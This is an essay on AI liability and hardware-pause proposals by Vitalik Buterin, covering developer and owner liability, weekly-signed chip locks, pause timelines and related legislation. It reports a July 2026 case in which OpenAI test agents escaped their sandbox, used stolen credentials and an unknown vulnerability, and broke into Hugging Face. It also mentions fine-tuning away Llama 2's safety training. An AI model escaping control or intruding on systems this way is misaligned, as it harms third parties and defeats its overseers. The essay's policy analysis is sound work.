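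Buterin accepts that deployer liability would help little here, but argues it would also do little harm. On developer liability, he relies partly on the "speed-bump" of having to fine-tune the safeguards away. In American tort law, a third party's deliberate wrongdoing can break the legal link between the original act and the harm, but it usually does not if that wrongdoing was one of the foreseeable risks that made the original act careless.

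Developers can easily foresee that people will remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. A developer that publishes a model with a dangerous ability can therefore hardly claim that its misuse was unforeseeable. The developer should have a stronger defense against liability if someone used fine-tuning to add an ability the model did not have before.

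Making developers pay for all misuse of a published model would probably stop them from publishing any capable model, which would defeat much of the purpose of d/acc. One compromise is to hold a developer liable only for harm that its release made substantially easier to cause than existing tools did. This would be fairer, but liability would be harder to prove. The victim would have to show which model the attacker used and that other models would not have worked as well, and the only records may be on the attacker's computer. Better records probably exist for a closed model, but the developer being sued holds them.

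### Charging the owners of hacked equipment

Buterin's least familiar idea is to make the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, perhaps by hacking it, and uses it in a catastrophically harmful action. The owner may never have chosen to use AI at all. He thought such owners were more certain to have money than ordinary users. Besides discouraging recklessness, the rule would give people everywhere a reason to secure their computers and biology laboratories before an attack. He mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a similar way to encourage info-defence.

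The idea makes most sense for scarce and dangerous equipment. Suppose a company makes DNA to order and has enough insurance to cover a $10 billion attack. If an AI has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of hijacking its machines for such an attack, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A $50,000 precaution that removes the risk is worth buying, but without liability the company might consider only its own losses and decline.

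Ordinary servers are different, because an AI that cannot get into one will try the next. Securing one server among millions prevents almost no harm, though securing most of them would prevent a great deal. Liability would also fall on whichever owner's server the AI happened to break into, often a school or a small clinic with no security staff and no way to pay. The software's manufacturer can usually prevent the harm at lower cost, because one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

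### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

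OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user, and a victim would know whom to sue. But Buterin's argument that customers can demand safer products doesn't cover this test, because it involved no customers. The pressure to make internal tests safe has to come from third parties who can sue the developer, or from the state.

The agents hacked equipment belonging to OpenAI, whose research network they crossed on their way out, and to Hugging Face. Under Buterin's rule, Hugging Face would not be liable, because the attack was not catastrophic. If the agents had gone on to use its servers to shut down hospitals, holding Hugging Face liable would seem unfair, provided it had taken reasonable care. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and no owner can fix a flaw that nobody has found. OpenAI could also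 have prevented the harm at lower cost, since isolating one test properly costs much less than preparing every company on the internet for an escape.

California takes a similar view in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that people with internet-connected systems should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, but Buterin's rule would make them pay for some of that protection.

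Making owners liable could still be worthwhile, because better security at Hugging Face also protects against criminals, foreign militaries and anonymous users of open-weight models, whom courts may never reach. A narrower rule would keep much of this benefit. An owner would pay only if it had failed to take a well-known precaution, such as installing a fix that had been available for a month, and only for damages the attacker could not pay. The rule should also protect owners who report attacks promptly. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI took responsibility, and a company afraid of being sued might not have disclosed it.

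California's suit does not quite test liability in the sense Buterin meant. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. None of these remedies depends on how much Hugging Face lost, which helps when a near miss does little damage. Hanson's formula would also help in such cases. If the loss was $5 million and three of his conditions contributed (agency, negligent monitoring and theft), damages would grow from a base of $15 million to $120 million.

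An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument might help in a negligence case, where courts consider what is normal in an industry, but it would be no defence under strict liability. Four nonprofits had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they too ask for a court order instead of damages.

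### What lawmakers have done

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

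A revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people harmed by a defect do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer. That might include someone who sells a model after removing its safeguards. But only individuals can claim compensation, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

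California left liability out of its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product-liability law.

Congress showed much more interest in AI liability after the Hugging Face attack. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration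 has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) expected conflict over who would pay. An earlier Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what happened at Hugging Face. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim could then sue a developer over an escape during testing, even if no customer was involved. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it would not rely on lawsuits alone. It has one Republican backer and would leave stronger state laws in place. Most of its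 measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

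## How would the hardware soft pause work, and would it buy time?

Because liability cannot reach militaries or undo a final catastrophe, Buterin offered a second proposal, which he would back only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". The world would build the ability to cut available compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This "soft pause" is meant to give people more time to prepare.

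Buterin wrote that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid vaccines suggest that ten years is more realistic. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, whereas new vaccines had typically taken a decade or more. Refitting buildings would be slower, but making ten years' ordinary progress on secure software in one year would still be valuable.

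### A weekly permission to run

In the simplest version, owners would register their AI hardware and prove where it is, so that governments could order them to switch it off. In Buterin's more advanced version, all newly made industrial-scale AI equipment would contain a trusted chip, a small processor designed to resist tampering. Every week, the chip would need new cryptographic signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The equipment would stop running if any of the three signatures were missing.

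The same three signatures would work on every machine because they would not name a device. The signers therefore could not authorise one army's computers without authorising everyone's. They might still give the signatures secretly to a favoured user, which is probably why Buterin suggests an optional zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A chip that required this proof would accept only signatures that anybody could copy.

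This all-or-nothing design is his answer to governments exempting their own militaries from safety rules. Lawmakers can write exceptions into a legal order to shut down, but these chips have no mechanism for exempting anyone, including hospitals.

Consumer devices would have no such chip. Buterin wanted to avoid kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries, and a 90–99% cut in available computing power doesn't require either. He also expected people to oppose extending the scheme to their own computers, because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance.

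### When one signer fails

Requiring all three signatures makes the hardware easy to stop, including by accident. Suppose each body independently fails to provide its signature in 0.1% of weeks, because of a power cut or a lost key. The hardware needs three signatures a week, or 156 a year, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. On average, much of the world's AI would stop by mistake once every six or seven years, until the missing signature arrived.

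Accepting any two of the three would reduce the risk to about 1 in 6,000 a year, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objection. A better option would be to keep the weekly schedule but let each signature remain valid for four weeks, which gives a signer most of a month to repair a fault. A deliberate stop would then take up to four weeks instead of one. Even one week is slow for what Buterin describes as a "fast-paced battle" against a runaway AI, so the scheme is much better suited to a danger that people can foresee.

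### The machines already in use

Hardware installed before the scheme begins would have no trusted chip. If the world's stock doubles every year and every new machine has the chip, the old hardware would fall to 10% of the total in about 3.3 years and 1% in 6.6 years. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the old hardware would fall to 10% in 1.9 years and 1% in 3.9 years.

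If every new machine had a trusted chip from January 2028, which would be quick for a worldwide change to chip design, a 90% cut in available computing power would become possible around the end of 2029 and a 99% cut in late 2031. If superintelligence is less than three years away, as some people think it may be, even the 90% cut would come just in time or too late. Registration and legal orders could cover some of the older AI chips, since most are in large data centres that inspectors can find, but those orders could contain exemptions.

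### How much progress would the cut undo?

Buterin targets hardware because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute for several generations. It also depends on efficiency, and Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Combined with hardware growth, this increases developers' effective capacity about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3). On that measure, a tenfold cut in available compute removes one year of progress, and a hundredfold cut removes two.

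Efficiency would probably keep improving during the pause. After two years at the same rate, a task would need a ninth of the computation, which would nearly cancel a 90% cut. After a 99% cut, developers would still have only 9% of their old effective capacity. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so the cut should slow these gains, but nobody has good evidence on how much. The case for a cut nearer 99% than 90% is therefore strong.

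Ending the pause is harder than Buterin's outline suggests. If factories kept making chips for two years, the stock would grow elevenfold while the software became nine times as efficient. Switching everything on at once would give developers nearly a hundred times their pre-pause capacity, so two years of progress would arrive in a week. The signatures could instead include a limit on how many hours a day each chip may run. The limit would be the same for every device, so the signers could raise it gradually without favouring anyone.

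### Switching off a service that a billion people use

Buterin argues that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. An actual pause would do a great deal, because more than a billion people use AI and many businesses now depend on it. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A two-year pause would remove much of that revenue from companies that already expect to earn less than they spend.

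Suppose the pause cost the world $5 trillion. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so even if a catastrophe destroyed only one year's output, the pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about four percentage points. The economic case is therefore good if the danger is real, but if the signers react to a false alarm, the world loses $5 trillion for no benefit.

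The pause would also hamper defenders, because they use AI too. The extra time is meant for work such as finding software bugs and designing vaccines, but the pause would shut down the best tools for it. Defenders would have to rely on whatever AI still ran on old or consumer hardware.

### Supercomputers and laptops

Buterin saw the pause as a stopgap, because he thought a laptop could probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. For running a model, that five-year estimate now looks far too long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single top-end gaming chip matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Buterin runs a capable open-weight model, Qwen3.5:35B, on a laptop at up to 90 tokens a second, according to Leodex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models*.

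Training DeepSeek v3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A laptop that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need about 1,000 years to do the same. Efficiency gains of three times a year would reduce that time by a factor of 243 over five years. If laptop chips also became 1.35 times as fast each year, it would fall by a further factor of 4.5, to about one year. So Buterin's estimate is roughly right for training a model of that class, provided that efficiency gains measured in large data centres also apply to small machines, which they may not.

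Good AI models that run on laptops were trained in data centres or learned from larger models that were. A soft pause would cut off most of the supply of new ones, so laptops would catch up more slowly, but it could not withdraw models already published.

### Other ways to control AI hardware

Location checks are the most modest alternative. A chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. This can expose a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it from working.

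"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would do more than Buterin's lock. A secure processor would monitor an AI chip's activity and enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on very large training runs, while ordinary services continued. This would avoid most of the disruption of a shutdown, but the processor would have to detect a forbidden computation even when its owner disguised it. Jack Clark's newsletter lists a cruder option, hardware that can run models but not train them. Developers now train models partly on other models' answers, so even this hardware could contribute to training.

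Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, compliance would be verified. The proposed training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is below what DeepSeek v3 used. Current AI services would stay available, so this plan would disrupt users much less than Buterin's. Its research ban would also slow the efficiency gains that could undo a hardware cut. But the plan would need inspectors to watch researchers, and it would have to start before the danger was obvious.

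The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040" scenario also depends on cooperation between the two countries. *5 plan a scenarios* describes them concentrating compute in particular countries outside the agreement, under military watch. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that such an arrangement lasts only while both governments believe that a fast transition is too dangerous, which could change with a new president. A hardware lock would be somewhat sturdier, because a new president who wanted to end the pause would need the signers' consent or a supply of unlocked chips, not just a change of policy.

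Governments already regulate hardware through export controls, but Buterin dislikes their premise that "our side" is trustworthy and the other is not. He makes the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then get China to accept limits. Aschenbrenner thought China would agree once it saw it could not win, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and would rather limit everyone equally. Aschenbrenner's plan does not require trust at the start, but it gives China a strong reason to race harder or sabotage the leader. An equal limit is easiest to agree on while neither side knows who would win, so a growing American lead makes agreement harder.

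### Enforcement, tampering and abuse

A critic told Buterin that a soft pause was naive without military enforcement. Coinlive reported in January 2025 that he agreed it was a daunting task but thought it less difficult than other pauses, because countries would make the key decisions before the dangerous period, and anyone who cheated would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

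That is a good reply if owners cannot defeat the lock. They would have the machines in their own buildings for years, and a state could assign many engineers to unlocking them. If unlocking one chip took ten hours, 500 people could unlock 100,000 in a year. Designers can make this harder by putting the lock inside the main processor, and Buterin would add random inspections. A flaw in the lock's software would be worse, since one method might work on every machine. Against a determined government, the lock can probably cause months of delay and raise the chance of detection, but it cannot guarantee compliance.

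Any one signer could also abuse its position by demanding money or political concessions in return for its signature, or could prolong a pause indefinitely, since nothing in the mechanism ends it after two years. Buterin does not name the bodies or say who would appoint them. Requiring all three signatures does protect well against evasion, because a company, government or hostile AI that wanted to keep running during a pause would have to corrupt every signer. A rule that lets the hardware run again after two years unless all three vote to continue the pause would limit blackmail, but it would also let one corrupt signer end a pause that was still needed.

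Chipmakers would resist. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed kill switches, arguing that they create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its chips, so it also had reason to fear losing customers. A published design that every manufacturer had to use would reduce both worries, though Chinese manufacturers would have to adopt it too. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that AI chip factories are few and belong to big companies, which makes them easier to regulate than drug factories. The post predicts much more paperwork for the industry and little effect on ordinary freedom. It is persuasive that the factories could be policed, but less persuasive that the law could be passed over the industry's objections.

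### Chip bills, summits and pacing proposals

No government has adopted anything like the weekly signature. The closest American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The Washington Sun reported in December 2026 that Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. These measures are meant to keep chips from China, so they could supply some of the technology Buterin's proposal needs, but they would not provide the equal treatment it calls for.

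Diplomacy has moved a little closer to Buterin's approach. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Such a channel could help the two governments recognise an emergency together, but neither has offered to let an outside body switch off its computers.

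AI companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate, but he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. The limit could therefore become outdated, like SB-1047's training-cost threshold.

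Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also set out five things AI legislation should include, in an essay that Mowshowitz covered that week. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits and the soft pause could work together. With an agreed test of capability, the signers would know when to act, which Buterin's outline leaves to their judgement. The hardware lock would still work if a company falsified its test results.

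### What Buterin has said since

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on large AI data centres in December 2025. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reported that Buterin would rather build a pause button for use at a more dangerous time than slow AI immediately, and that he wanted rules to distinguish huge data centres from small systems. MEXC's looser account, *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, adds that he personally favoured a slower and more decentralised path. The two accounts are compatible if he thought a slowdown was useful but a pause button was more important.

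Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill in March 2026. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that it would halt new American data centres until national safeguards existed for workers, consumers and the environment. In the November elections, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow construction. These states have more than 40% of planned US data-centre capacity, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers*.

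A moratorium slows AI at once and needs no new chip, but it applies to only one country and leaves every existing machine running. It would also delay the soft pause. If it slowed the growth of the world's hardware stock from 3.3-fold a year to twofold, unlocked hardware would take 3.3 years instead of 1.9 to fall to 10% of the total.

Buterin became more favourable to slowing AI development during 2026. Coinlive reported that he considered eight years to human-level AI safer than four, and thought a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable. He doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. In July he said he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about plans that would concentrate control in a few governments or companies. He wanted people to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis or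 a large security threat, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that by 9 November Buterin backed slowing the race to build data centres.

Agreed warning signs would fill a gap in the original scheme, but a severe economic crisis is a poor choice of sign. It may have nothing to do with AI, and it could come long after the dangerous capability appears. Attempts by AI systems to escape supervision would give earlier and more relevant warning, if companies reported them honestly.

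*Contra Scott on SURA*, from late November, closes with proposals that apply shared control to individual models. EconoTimes describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between countries so that no single organisation held them all. Like the three signatures, this would let each participant stop the system. It could start with one willing lab and would not switch off anyone else's services, but it would not constrain a rival that kept its weights in one place.

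Splitting a model between distant sites would also make it slow. If half of a model sat 8,000 kilometres from the other half, each token would need a round trip of about 80 milliseconds through optical fibre, which would limit one conversation to about 12 tokens a second, compared with 90 on Buterin's laptop. The operator could make up the lost output by serving many people at once, and the delay might be acceptable for a model too dangerous for one company to control.
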